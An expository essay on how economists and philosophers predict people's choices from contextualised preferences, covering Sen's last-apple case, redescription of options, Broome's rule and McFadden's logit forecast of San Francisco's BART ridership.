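# Contextualised preferences and predicting what people will prefer in unfamiliar situations

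## What a contextualised preference is and why it does not carry over by itself

A contextualised preference is a preference that a person has at a particular moment and in particular circumstances. Preferences are ordinarily stated without a time or place, as in "Ruth prefers tea to coffee." A contextualised version would be "At 8 this morning, tired and at home, Ruth preferred tea to coffee." Economists, psychologists and philosophers use preferences to explain and predict people's choices. Many of the choices they would like to predict are unlike any they have observed, such as whether to buy a product not yet on sale, how much to buy at a price nobody has charged, or what to do in a decision most people make once. Even a completely accurate description of Ruth's preference this morning leaves open what she will drink this evening.

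### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It belongs to somebody, concerns value rather than fact, and compares one thing with another, so Ruth can like coffee very much and still prefer tea. Economists usually also require preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two things, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if someone who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as juice, also ranks tea at least as high as juice. A strict ordering is a complete and transitive ranking without ties.

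An option is something a person can choose, such as a cup of tea. A menu is the set of options available in one choice, such as the tea, coffee and orange juice in Ruth's kitchen on Monday. The context is the menu together with the surroundings and the chooser's own state. Ruth's context on Monday is those three drinks, at home, at 8 in the morning, when she is tired. A choice function maps each context to the available option the person chooses. If she is indifferent between two drinks, it may include both.

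Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, give an example in which the only context is the menu of available options. Someone takes an apple from every menu that contains one, and a banana when the choice is between a banana and a coconut. The ranking apple, banana, coconut reproduces all of these choices. No ranking can reproduce the choices of someone who takes the apple when all three fruits are available but the banana when only the apple and banana are. The first choice requires ranking the apple at least as high as the banana, while the second requires ranking the banana higher.

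Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation as a menu paired with an "ancillary condition", a feature of the choice environment that may affect behaviour, such as when the choice is made or which option is labelled the status quo. They aim to judge welfare, so they include a condition like hunger in the description of the options, since it affects how much a person benefits from eating. For prediction, it is simpler to treat hunger and tiredness as part of the context.

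A choice function specifies what a person would choose in every context, including contexts that never arise. Someone observing Ruth's kitchen sees her choices in only a few of these contexts, and prediction means inferring what she would choose in the others.

### What a prediction has to add

Call this morning's context *m* and this evening's context *e*. "Ruth prefers tea to coffee in *m*" is logically compatible with her preferring tea, preferring coffee or having no preference in *e*. To predict her preference in *e* from her preference in *m*, a forecaster needs a bridging assumption, which consists of a claim about which features of a context affect how Ruth ranks the two drinks and a claim that *m* and *e* do not differ in those features. Either claim can be wrong while the other is right. If only tiredness matters, and Ruth is as tired tonight as she was this morning, she will prefer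 tea tonight.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives an example of this from her own mornings. She drinks coffee one day and tea the next, although both are in the house on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to keep her nerves down. But if he describes the options only as "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", he has to suppose that her preference changed overnight, that she acted against it, or that she is indifferent. Indifference does not fit, because on each day she would have made the same choice even if he had mislaid the drink she wanted and she had to go to some trouble to get it. He therefore has to describe the options in more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting, how much coffee is left, how late she is running, and perhaps whether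 she wants to impress a tea drinker in the room. The simple model is usable on ordinary mornings, but as Thoma remarks, it stops applying when an important meeting comes up.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, lists the assumptions that economists rely on when they use preferences to predict choices. Two of them are bridging assumptions. Context independence means that a person ranks two options the same way in every context, whatever else is available. Stability means that the ranking stays largely the same over the period that the economist studies. Hausman regards context independence as a huge idealisation, but a harmless one when the contexts do not differ in anything the person is sensitive to. A buyer comparing a shortlist of cars, for example, may face only one relevant context. But whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much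 he ate at dinner, how his stomach feels, whether he is on a diet and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. To satisfy the assumption strictly, Jack would need preferences between complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops, and nobody has a full set of those. Hausman therefore suggests refining the options only as far as the application requires. A forecaster who knows about Thoma's meetings can then predict what she will drink on many mornings, but will still be wrong when she drinks tea on a quiet day because of a sore throat.

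The forecaster therefore faces a trade-off between how many situations a preference covers and how likely it is to be true. The broad preference "Ruth prefers tea to coffee" yields a prediction for every morning, café and evening, but if the forecaster takes it to hold without exception, one freely chosen coffee refutes it. The narrow preference "Ruth prefers tea to coffee at 8 on a Monday, at home, tired, with no meeting that day" is much less likely to be false, mostly because it seldom applies. Bernheim and Rangel note that if every feature of a decision problem were built into the objects of choice, each object would be available in only one decision problem. A preference could then accommodate any behaviour, and past choices would give no guidance about future ones.

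Reading the broad statement as "Ruth usually prefers tea" is often sensible, but it does not remove the assumption. If she took tea on 18 of 20 observed mornings, she will probably take it tomorrow morning, provided that tomorrow resembles those twenty. Those observations are little help in predicting what she will choose on an evening after a heavy dinner.

The evidence gives reason to doubt that people's preferences hold steady across contexts. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, starts from the finding in psychology and behavioural economics that choices often depend on contextual factors that seem irrelevant. He objects to the common reply that people have underlying context-independent preferences which psychological factors distort, because it tacitly assumes an "inner rational agent" inside each person. Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not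 taken*, trace the difficulty to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who separated the theory of choice from psychology at the start of the twentieth century and so had to justify the assumption that preferences are consistent and stable. They argue that modern defenders of rational-choice theory must justify it too.

### What one assumption is worth

Counting the possible menus shows how much we rely on a bridging assumption. Ten drinks have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. One of these is empty and ten contain a single drink, which leaves 1,013 menus that give Ruth a choice.

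Suppose first that she has one strict ordering of the ten drinks and applies it to every menu. Her choices from the 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs reveal the whole ordering, and from any larger menu she will take the drink that beats each of the others on it. Those 45 choices therefore determine her choice from all 1,013 menus, including the 968 that nobody has seen her choose from. An observer can learn the same ordering from only nine choices by offering her all ten drinks, removing the one she takes, offering the remaining nine, and continuing down to the last pair.

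Without that assumption, each menu can have its own preference, unconnected with the rest. Suppose an observer has recorded her choice from 1,012 menus, every one except the full set of ten drinks. Her choice from the full set could still be any of the ten, and the record gives no reason to expect one over another unless the observer assumes some link between menus.

Three drinks give three pairs and one menu of three, so if Ruth always picks exactly one drink, her choices can form 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns. Only six come from a fixed strict ordering. With ten drinks there are 3,628,800 strict orderings, while the number of possible patterns has 690 digits. The assumption that she has a fixed ordering allows prediction because it excludes nearly all of these patterns. Dietrich and List count it in the assumption's favour that it can also be tested, because some sets of choices fit no preference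 relation.

Most of the useful models of context-dependent choice fall between one ordering for everything and a separate preference for every menu. They let the context matter, but only in a limited number of ways. Suppose that Ruth's ranking depends on whether she is at home or at work and on whether she is tired or rested, but not on the other drinks available. There are now 4,052 contexts but only four orderings, and 180 pairwise choices are enough to determine them.

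### How a situation can be new

The count covered only one kind of novelty, a new menu of known options. Ruth has chosen between drinks two at a time, and now a café offers her five of those drinks at once. The forecaster has to assume that the other three do not change how she ranks any two. Hausman describes an exception, a person who prefers bread to cereal for breakfast when there is butter but prefers cereal when there is none.

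A different problem arises if the café adds a drink that Ruth has never come across, because no ranking fitted to her earlier choices includes it. Dietrich and List point out that such a ranking supports predictions only about the options it includes, unless there is some way to extrapolate, and they look for one in the properties that new options share with old ones. Context independence doesn't help, because it would only keep Ruth's ranking of the new drink the same in every context, and there is no record of how she ranks it in any of them.

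A person can face the same options in new circumstances. For example, Ruth may fill in a hotel's breakfast card the night before instead of choosing at the table. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who picks *x* over *y* when choosing as the benefits arrive, but *y* over *x* when choosing one period earlier. The alternatives and their payoffs are the same both times, and only the time of choosing differs.

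The chooser may also have changed, whether over an hour, as when she gets hungry, or over years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lists habit, imitation of others, parental influence and religious conviction among researchers' explanations for lasting changes of preference. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes a milder case, in which a person wants oranges if and only if she has been eating apples all week. Her earlier choices are part of what makes the next context new. Asking her in advance may not help, because she can want apples today and wrongly believe she will want them tomorrow. Armstrong takes this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time rather than at a single moment.

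These kinds of novelty often occur together. A new job may bring an unfamiliar canteen, drinks Ruth has not tried and, after a few months, a coffee habit. Distinguishing between the kinds is still useful, because an assumption that handles one may not help with another.

### Mental states or summaries of behaviour

Philosophers and economists disagree about what a preference is. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) sets out the two main positions. Behaviourists think that saying Ruth has a preference redescribes a pattern in her behaviour, while mentalists think it attributes to her a real psychological state that helps to cause the behaviour. Hausman, a mentalist, takes a preference to be an evaluation that includes everything relevant to the choice except the person's beliefs and the constraints on her. Many economists lean towards behaviourism, which Thoma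 defends. Functionalists take a position between the two, identifying a preference by its role in evaluating options and motivating action.

The dispute affects prediction most clearly when people's beliefs influence their choices. Hausman borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli tonight. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony likes Vesuvio better but wrongly believes that it is closed. Next week, both men know that Vesuvio is open. A forecaster who had recorded only where they ate would wrongly predict that Tony will return to Bella Napoli.

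Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, answers this kind of objection by accepting what she calls a limited mentalism: the modeller should describe the options in a way that fits the person's beliefs. Under that description, Tony chose Bella Napoli from a menu without Vesuvio, and the forecast is correct. Hausman replies that an observer can no longer tell from the behaviour what the options were. That seems correct, but his own view has the same problem, because on either view the forecaster has to find out what Tony believed.

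The readings also differ over evidence. Strict behaviourists would test economic theories against choices alone. Dietrich and List see no principled reason to exclude what people say about themselves, or physiological measurements. They add that a theory's content can go beyond its evidence, just as archaeologists study pots and pans to learn how people lived. This difference matters when the option is new. In Hausman's election example, past votes between two candidates help to predict a vote between two others only to the extent that they are evidence of what the voter thinks of the new candidates' policies and personalities.

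Thoma can agree with much of this. If someone repeatedly chooses tea on days with important meetings, that suggests a general wish to stay calm, which may show up again in situations nobody has observed. She holds that an observer can infer this wish directly from the choices, without supposing that a half-awake person making coffee has ever formed an attitude to "coffee on a day with no meeting, when I am not running late". The simple wish may therefore be more likely to carry over than the detailed preference.

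Neither reading supplies the bridging assumption. Hausman says that context independence is false of preferences, whether they are understood as mental states or as behaviour. It also does not help to define Ruth's preference as what she *would* choose if someone offered her tea and coffee tonight. She has not made that choice, so a statement about what she would choose is already a prediction.

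## The guest who leaves the last apple: building the context into the options

Thoma's flatmate made sense of her tea drinking by describing the drinks in more detail. Economists and philosophers have tried the same approach with choices that depend on which other options are available. A well-known case comes from Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest finds one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but taking the last one would be rude, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

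### Why no ranking fits the guest

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, write Sen's two choices as C({*x*, *y*}) = {*x*} and C({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = {*y*}, where C is the guest's choice function, *x* is taking nothing, *y* is taking the apple in the basket and *z* is taking a second apple.

These choices violate contraction consistency, which economists also call Chernoff's condition or condition α. It requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu also chooses it from any smaller menu made by removing other options. In symbols, if *y* is in C(T), and S is a subset of T that contains *y*, then *y* is in C(S). The guest chooses *y* from T = {*x*, *y*, *z*}, so the condition requires her to choose *y* from S = {*x*, *y*}, but she chooses *x*.

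Anyone who chooses by a single ranking satisfies the condition, because an option that ranks at least as high as everything in T also ranks at least as high as everything in S. The guest violates the condition, so no ranking of *x*, *y* and *z* fits her choices. Nor does any ranking fit someone who takes the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, but takes the banana when the coconut is gone. A forecaster who saw the guest take an apple from a basket of two and relied on contraction consistency would wrongly predict that she would take the last one.

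*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) defines four consistency conditions, of which contraction consistency is the weakest. The guest violates even this condition, yet does not seem irrational to anyone who knows about table manners. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as her objectives, values or norms.

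A menu can also matter because it carries information. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), a restaurant customer offered steak or fish orders fish. The waiter then remembers that snails and frog's legs are also available, and the customer switches to steak. He wants steak only from a good kitchen, and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails. Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate this case from the apple. The customer cares about the quality of the steak, which doesn't depend on the menu, and he treats the snails only as evidence of that quality. A forecaster who understands this can predict that he would also order steak at a restaurant without snails if a friend had recommended it. The guest's concern is different, because you can't describe the rudeness of taking the last apple without mentioning what else is in the basket.

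### Redescribing what the guest takes

The usual repair is to say that the guest faces different options in the two cases. With one apple in the basket, she can take the last apple or take nothing. With two, she can take an apple and leave another, or take nothing. Both of her choices fit a ranking that puts taking an apple and leaving another first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. Contraction consistency no longer applies to the two choices, because the larger menu does not contain the option of taking the last apple.

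We can also use the new description to predict that the guest will take one apple from a basket of five, since she can again take one and leave others. This prediction relies on the bridging assumption that taking one apple out of two is the same option as taking one out of five. That assumption could be wrong, because she may think it rude to take one of the last two apples if three other guests are still waiting for fruit.

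### What happens when every menu makes a new option

This method doesn't limit how finely a modeller may describe the options. In the extreme case that Bernheim and Rangel described, options from different menus always count as different, so an apple from a basket of two is a different option from an apple from a basket of three. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that inconsistency then becomes logically impossible, and Dietrich and List make a similar argument.

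Any choice function C, however erratic, can be reproduced by a complete and transitive ranking if each option includes its menu. Each option *x* on a menu S becomes the pair (*x*, S), and S becomes a new menu S\* that contains all of these pairs. Since every pair includes its menu, no pair appears on two menus. The pair (*x*, S) gets a utility of 1 if the person chooses *x* from S, and 0 if she does not. These utilities rank all the pairs completely and transitively. Each new menu has at least one pair with utility 1, because the person always chooses something, so the highest-ranked pairs on S\* correspond exactly to the options she chooses from S.

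Contraction consistency restricts choices only when one menu contains another. None of the new menus contains another, so the condition holds trivially.

The proof also shows why such a ranking is useless for prediction. Let T be a menu from which nobody has seen the person choose. None of the pairs (*x*, T) has appeared in an observed choice, so the observations don't restrict their utilities. A modeller can give utility 1 to any one of them and 0 to the rest, and the ranking will fit the past choices equally well. Ruth's ten drinks become 5,110 options, and ranking them helps a forecaster no more than listing an unconnected preference for every menu.

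In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood describes a further problem, which concerns choices between gambles. Expected utility theory values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The theorems that derive these utilities from a person's preferences assume that the same outcome can occur in many gambles, as a certainty in one and a small chance in another. If each outcome belongs to only one choice situation, the gambles these theorems require do not exist.

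Wedgwood imagines a choice between a career in the army and one in the church, where neither seems better than the other. He then adds a third option, the same army career with a salary $500 higher. The original army career is no longer worth considering, since the better-paid one beats it, but the church still is. One could say that the original careers become different prospects when the third is available. Wedgwood replies that this would be fatal for theorists who take utility to be merely a way of representing preferences, because they need the representation theorems.

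### Coarser options, and who decides how coarse

The useful descriptions lie between "an apple" and "an apple from this exact basket". Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a general method for constructing them. For each option, the modeller states which instances of choosing it count as the same act, meaning that they do not differ in any feature the person's criteria refer to. For the guest, that feature is whether the apple is the last one. A refined option is the original option together with a class of menus from which choosing it is the same act. The result is the ordinary theory if every choice of an apple is the same act, and the list of option-menu pairs if no two are.

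Suppose a basket holds between one and ten identical apples, and the guest takes either one apple or nothing.

- If "an apple" is a single option, her choices can follow only two patterns: she always takes one or she never does. A single observation would settle which, but Sen's guest follows neither.
- If every basket makes a new option, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and observing nine baskets leaves the tenth open.
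- If only the last apple counts as different, there are four patterns. One choice from a basket with a single apple and one from any fuller basket are enough to predict her choices from all ten.

The coarser options restore prediction as long as the modeller has grouped the acts correctly. The method doesn't show how to group them, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues take the grouping as given. Sen's two choices are compatible with several norms. The guest may avoid taking the last fruit of any kind, or she may follow a rule that covers only apples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also imagine a convention about mangoes alone, under which one leaves the last mango if older people are at the table. These norms lead to different predictions about a basket with one pear in it, and watching the guest choose apples will never show which norm she follows. The forecaster has to ask her, watch her with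 other fruit, or know the local customs.

Checking choices for consistency will not reveal that a description of the options is too fine. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that if choices satisfy any of their four consistency conditions, they still satisfy it after the modeller refines the description, while choices that violate all four may satisfy them after refinement. A modeller who cared only about fitting past choices would therefore have no reason to stop refining. An apparent inconsistency may mean that the person is incoherent or that the description leaves out something she cares about, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues doubt that an outside observer can ever be certain which.

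Dietrich and List compare this predicament to one in physics. When Mercury departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. He had earlier explained the irregular orbit of Uranus the same way, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. "The last apple" is a similar postulate. The modeller designed it to account for the guest's past choices, so the evidence for it has to come from choices not used to construct it, such as what the guest does with a single pear.

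Bossert and Suzumura instead leave the options unchanged and shorten the menu. They list which options a norm rules out on each menu and assume that the person chooses the best of the rest. When there is only one apple, the norm rules it out, so taking nothing is the only option left. A ranking that places an apple above nothing then fits both of the guest's choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last one, even though he would leave the last pear.

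Bossert and Suzumura's method also needs information from outside the choices. They allow any list of prohibitions that leaves at least one option on each menu. A modeller who wrote the list after seeing the choices could prohibit everything the person had not chosen, and a ranking that treats all options as equally good would then fit any behaviour. Bossert and Suzumura say their theory coexists peacefully with Sen's criticism. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that repairs of this kind, including their own, reinforce the criticism, because a modeller must already know what the person cares about to make them. That seems right, and it applies to prediction at least as much as to judgements of rationality.

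### Broome's rule

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome tried to limit redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. These preferences go round in a circle, so no ranking fits them. The circle disappears if staying at home instead of visiting Rome is a different outcome from staying at home instead of mountaineering. Maurice then ranks staying at home instead of visiting Rome first, followed by visiting Rome, mountaineering, and finally staying at home instead of mountaineering.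 Broome's rule permits this only if it can be rational to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, for instance because only one is cowardly.

Under this rule, taking the last apple is a different option from taking any other apple, because good manners are a reason to care about the difference. Taking one of seven apples is the same option as taking one of eight, unless there is some reason to care about the number. A rational guest who takes an apple from a basket of seven will therefore take one from a basket of eight. The rule makes prediction possible again, at least for rational people, and limits how finely the modeller should divide the options.

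But the modeller then needs a theory of which preferences are rational. Many economists follow David Hume in thinking that reason requires preferences to be consistent with each other but does not limit their content. Broome argued that this moderate view collapses into a more extreme one, on which rationality imposes hardly any constraints (summarised in Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?*, 2010). The option-menu pairs show how this happens. If it can be rational to prefer anything to anything, the rule allows every distinction, so any behaviour is consistent.

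Broome's rule also poses a more practical difficulty for forecasters, because people care about things they have no reason to care about. A guest who believes that even numbers are unlucky may take an apple from a basket of seven and refuse one from a basket of eight. A forecaster who used Broome's rule would treat these as the same choice and get one of them wrong. For a guest with no manners, the rule draws a distinction that doesn't affect what he does, and the forecaster has to observe an extra choice to find that out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' method can handle both guests because it groups acts by what the person cares about. But someone has to discover what that is, whereas Broome's rule lets a forecaster start from general views about what is reasonable, which may be the best information she has about a guest she has never met.

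### Keeping tastes fixed

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker used the same device to deal with changes over time. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed that economists treat tastes as stable and much the same for everyone. On their account, people buy goods to produce the underlying commodities they want. A person can start buying different things because a good now yields more or less of a commodity, even though their taste for that commodity hasn't changed.

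In their account of heroin addiction, the commodity is euphoria. Consuming euphoria now means that the user will need more heroin to produce the same amount later, but his demand for euphoria does not fall much as this happens. Suppose one dose at first yields ten units of euphoria and, after a year of use, only five. If the user cuts back from ten units to eight, he now needs 1.6 doses, so his heroin use has risen by 60 per cent with no change in his taste for euphoria.

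In fashion, the commodity is social distinction. A coat that set its owner apart a few years ago no longer does, so she buys a different kind, although she wants distinction just as much as before.

Saying that a person wants euphoria rather than heroin is much like replacing "an apple" with "the last apple". Unlike option-menu pairs, which are empty, this description comes with assumptions about how past consumption affects the present. The heroin account implies, for example, that a heavier past user needs a larger dose for the same effect, which researchers can check. The fashion account is less helpful to a forecaster. It implies that people will abandon a style once it stops setting them apart, but predicting what they will buy instead requires knowing which novelties other people will approve of. Stigler and Becker accept that even the buyers need subtle judgement to know this.

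They defended fixed tastes by arguing that no other approach was comparably general and powerful. Richard Bradley replied in *Becker's Thesis and Three Models of Preference Change* (2009) that keeping tastes fixed requires assumptions about changes in people's underlying beliefs, and that these may be just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace and no better constrained by evidence. If an economist can explain each surprising purchase by supposing that the buyer has changed her mind about what confers distinction, the theory will fit every purchase but predict very few of them.

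Dietrich and List criticise the strategy of describing the alternatives very finely and treating every apparent change of preference as the result of new information. The strategy requires the person to have assigned some probability in advance to every finely described outcome, so it cannot represent someone who was unaware of one. It also has trouble explaining preferences that switch back and forth. Learning rules possibilities out permanently, so the modeller has to keep adding alternatives to explain repeated reversals, and the list grows rapidly.

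Dietrich and List's other example is a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him inside. If his information could change but his preferences could not, he would have no reason to protect his present preference against a later one. Dietrich and List conclude that building the context into the options keeps tastes simple only by assuming that people have beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of alternatives. They prefer to treat the apple as one option and politeness as a property that depends on the menu.

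These objections are stronger against the fashion account than against the heroin account. For Stigler and Becker's heroin user, the amount of euphoria a dose produces changes without his having to learn anything. The number of alternatives need not grow much either, since one quantity, the effect of his past use, accounts for most of the change. A forecaster could estimate that quantity from some users and apply it to others, but would have to assume that the drug affects them all in a similar way.

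## Forecasting train ridership before the trains ran: describing options by their properties

Stigler and Becker's heroin user was buying something he already knew. In the early 1970s, transport planners in the San Francisco Bay Area had to predict how many people would choose the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway that was still under construction and that nobody had yet ridden. Most commuters went to work by car or bus, and a ranking fitted to their choices between those two would not include the train.

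Planners at the time relied mostly on gravity models. A gravity model divides a city into zones and assumes that the number of trips between two zones rises with their populations or jobs and falls with the travel time between them, much as gravity does with mass and distance. The economist Daniel McFadden thought these models were too coarse. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) explains that adding up trips by zone discards facts about individuals, such as whether someone has a car available when she needs to leave. It is also very hard to get useful answers about a new rail line from a gravity model. In 1971 McFadden proposed modelling individual travellers instead and chose BART as the test. His team would fit a model to choices people made before the trains ran, then check whether it predicted what they did afterwards.

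### A train as a new mixture of familiar things

Such a forecast relies on an idea from the economist Kelvin Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966, reprinted in 1976). Lancaster assumed that each good has several characteristics in fixed proportions, and that people's preferences are over these characteristics rather than over the goods. A train journey might consist of a one-dollar fare, 50 minutes of sitting and 30 minutes of walking and waiting. Nobody in the Bay Area had chosen that combination, but commuters traded money against time spent sitting and walking whenever they chose between a bus and a car. If a forecaster can work out from those choices how much a person will pay to avoid ten minutes of walking, she can rank the train against the bus and the car before it exists.

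This requires two bridging assumptions. First, the forecaster's list must include every property that matters to the traveller and differs between the train and what he already uses. Second, each property must matter equally in the new option and the old ones. For example, a minute's walk to a station must be as unpleasant as a minute's walk to a bus stop.

### From properties to probabilities

Two commuters who face identical fares and travel times may still choose differently, because one of them minds noise or likes to be alone. The planner sees the fares and times but not these attitudes. McFadden therefore split the utility of each option *i* into two parts, Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ. Vᵢ is a weighted sum of the properties the planner has measured, and εᵢ stands for everything else, which the planner treats as random. Each person takes the option with the highest U. In the logit model, the probability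 of choosing option *i* from a menu of *n* options is

P(*i*) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)].

Kenneth Train's textbook chapter *Logit* (2012) traces the formula to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities. Later work by A. A. J. Marley and by McFadden linked it to random parts that follow the extreme value distribution.

McFadden's paper in Brown's *Proceedings of the Seminar on Emerging Transportation Planning Methods* (1978) describes the data. In 1973, before BART began running trains across the bay, his team had a sample of 771 commuters. Of these, 429 drove to work alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 went to the bus by car. The simpler of two models that the team fitted to these choices was

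V = −0.0412 × (cost ÷ wage) − 0.0201 × (minutes in the vehicle) − 0.0531 × (minutes walking and waiting) + constant.

Cost is in cents, the wage is in cents per minute after tax, and all figures are for the round trip. The team picked the weights that made the observed choices most probable. Dividing one weight by another shows that these commuters valued a minute in a vehicle at 49 per cent of their wage and a minute of walking or waiting at 129 per cent. The constant represents the average effect of everything the planner did not measure. It is zero by convention for walking to the bus and −0.892 for driving alone.

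A hypothetical commuter earns 10 cents a minute. Driving costs her $2 and takes 60 minutes. The bus costs $1, with 80 minutes on board and 20 of walking and waiting. V is therefore −2.92 for the car and −3.08 for the bus, which gives a 54 per cent probability that she drives. A train service then opens that costs $1, with 50 minutes on board and 30 of walking and waiting. If the train's constant is the same as the bus's, its V is −3.01, and the only change to the formula is one more term in the denominator. The probabilities become 36 per cent for the car, 31 for the bus and 33 for the train.

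We can't tell from the measured properties whether the train should have the same constant as the bus. If the train's constant should be −1, perhaps because the stations feel unsafe, its share falls from 33 per cent to 15. Lowering V by one unit has the same effect as adding 50 minutes on board, so a wrong constant can easily make the forecast wrong even if the travel times are accurate.

### The forecast

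For the BART forecast, the team used a longer list of properties. The model gave time in a car and time on a bus separate weights, and its added properties included the commuter's household income, the number of drivers at home and the number of cars per driver. The team then put the fares and travel times of 1975 into the model and compared its predictions with what a sample of commuters did that year. This tested the weights, which the team had fitted in advance, without requiring the team to guess in 1973 how fast or expensive the trains would be.

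McFadden's 2002 article reports that the model predicted that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, and that it actually carried 6.2 per cent. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, which he says was based very loosely on gravity-model calculations, "with a dollop of BART boosterism". According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), McFadden projected half as many riders as BART did.

This result is less impressive when we look at how people got to the station. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) gives the forecast for all seven ways of getting to work, including walking to BART. The famous figures come from a second calculation that leaves out that option and the four people in the sample who chose it.

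| Way of getting to work | Forecast, all options (%) | Observed (%) | Forecast without walking to BART (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Sharing a car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |

With every option included, the model predicted that BART would take 12.3 per cent of trips, but the observed share was 6.8 per cent. The prediction was closer to the official forecast than to the observed share. It implied that about 48 people in the sample would walk to BART, and four did. Excluding that option is a reasonable way to check how well the model handles the others, but nobody could have known in 1973 that it was the one to exclude. McFadden acknowledges that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong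 reasons" and overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

Even the match between 6.3 and 6.2 was partly luck. The two figures differ by about one commuter in a sample of 631, but the forecast for reaching BART by car alone, 5.3 per cent, had a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. McFadden's 1978 paper says that the forecast was closer than these errors would lead one to expect. The model also predicted totals much better than individual choices. For the 33 people who went to BART by car, the model's probabilities for that choice add up to only about nine. Most of the other expected riders came from people who drove all the way, so the two kinds of error cancelled in the total. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the 1973 model explained the 1975 choices.

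Still, the model did some of what McFadden wanted. Its forecasts for shared cars and for reaching BART by bus were close, and it gave a usable estimate for reaching BART by car, which nobody had done before.

### The red bus and the blue bus

In the logit formula, the odds of choosing one option over another are exp(V₁ − V₂). These odds depend only on the two options being compared, so adding or removing other options doesn't change them. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives, and McFadden calls it "a blessing and a curse". It is a probabilistic analogue of Hausman's context independence, and it lets a forecaster add a train by adding one term.

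Bierlaire works through a standard example of this problem with formulas in *Nested logit models*. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus, with equal travel times and equal V. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. The new bus gives drivers no reason to switch, so we would expect half the commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus. But the logit model gives each option a third of the commuters because all three have equal V. It therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus.

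Logit wrongly treats the random parts, which represent a person's unmeasured feelings about each bus, as independent. Someone who drives because he hates crowded buses will hate a crowded red bus too, but logit treats him as if he might like the red bus despite disliking the blue one.

Nested logit lets similar options share unmeasured properties. The modeller puts the two buses in a group, or nest, and gives the whole group the value

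V(bus) = λ × log[exp(V(red)/λ) + exp(V(blue)/λ)],

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller the more the buses have in common. The commuter chooses between the car and the group, and then between the colours. If all three options have V = 0, the probability of driving is 1/(1 + 2^λ). At λ = 1 this is the plain logit answer, a third. At λ = 0.5 it is 41 per cent, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches the sensible answer, a half.

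The modeller still has to find λ. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, a logit model with only two outcomes can never violate independence from irrelevant alternatives, so no amount of data on cars and blue buses would show how riders will divide once a red bus is added. The modeller needs either data on choices that included at least two similar options or a judgement that paint doesn't matter. That judgement is easy here, but it is harder to say in advance how much a train has in common with a bus.

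Mixed logit instead lets the weights differ from person to person. The modeller estimates how the weights vary across the population, calculates the logit probabilities for each set of weights, and averages them. McFadden's 1978 paper has a two-group version of this. Shoppers split evenly between the city centre and a mall, and then a second, equally good mall opens. Plain logit predicts that each of the three will get a third of the shoppers. Suppose that before the second mall opened, 95 per cent of the women went to the mall and 95 per cent of the men went to the centre. Applying logit to each sex separately leaves the centre with 2.6 per cent of the women and 90.5 per cent of the men, or 46.5 per cent of everybody, which is close to the half one would expect even though the formula still has its flaw within each group. McFadden concluded that a forecaster can often correct most of the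 error by dividing the population finely enough.

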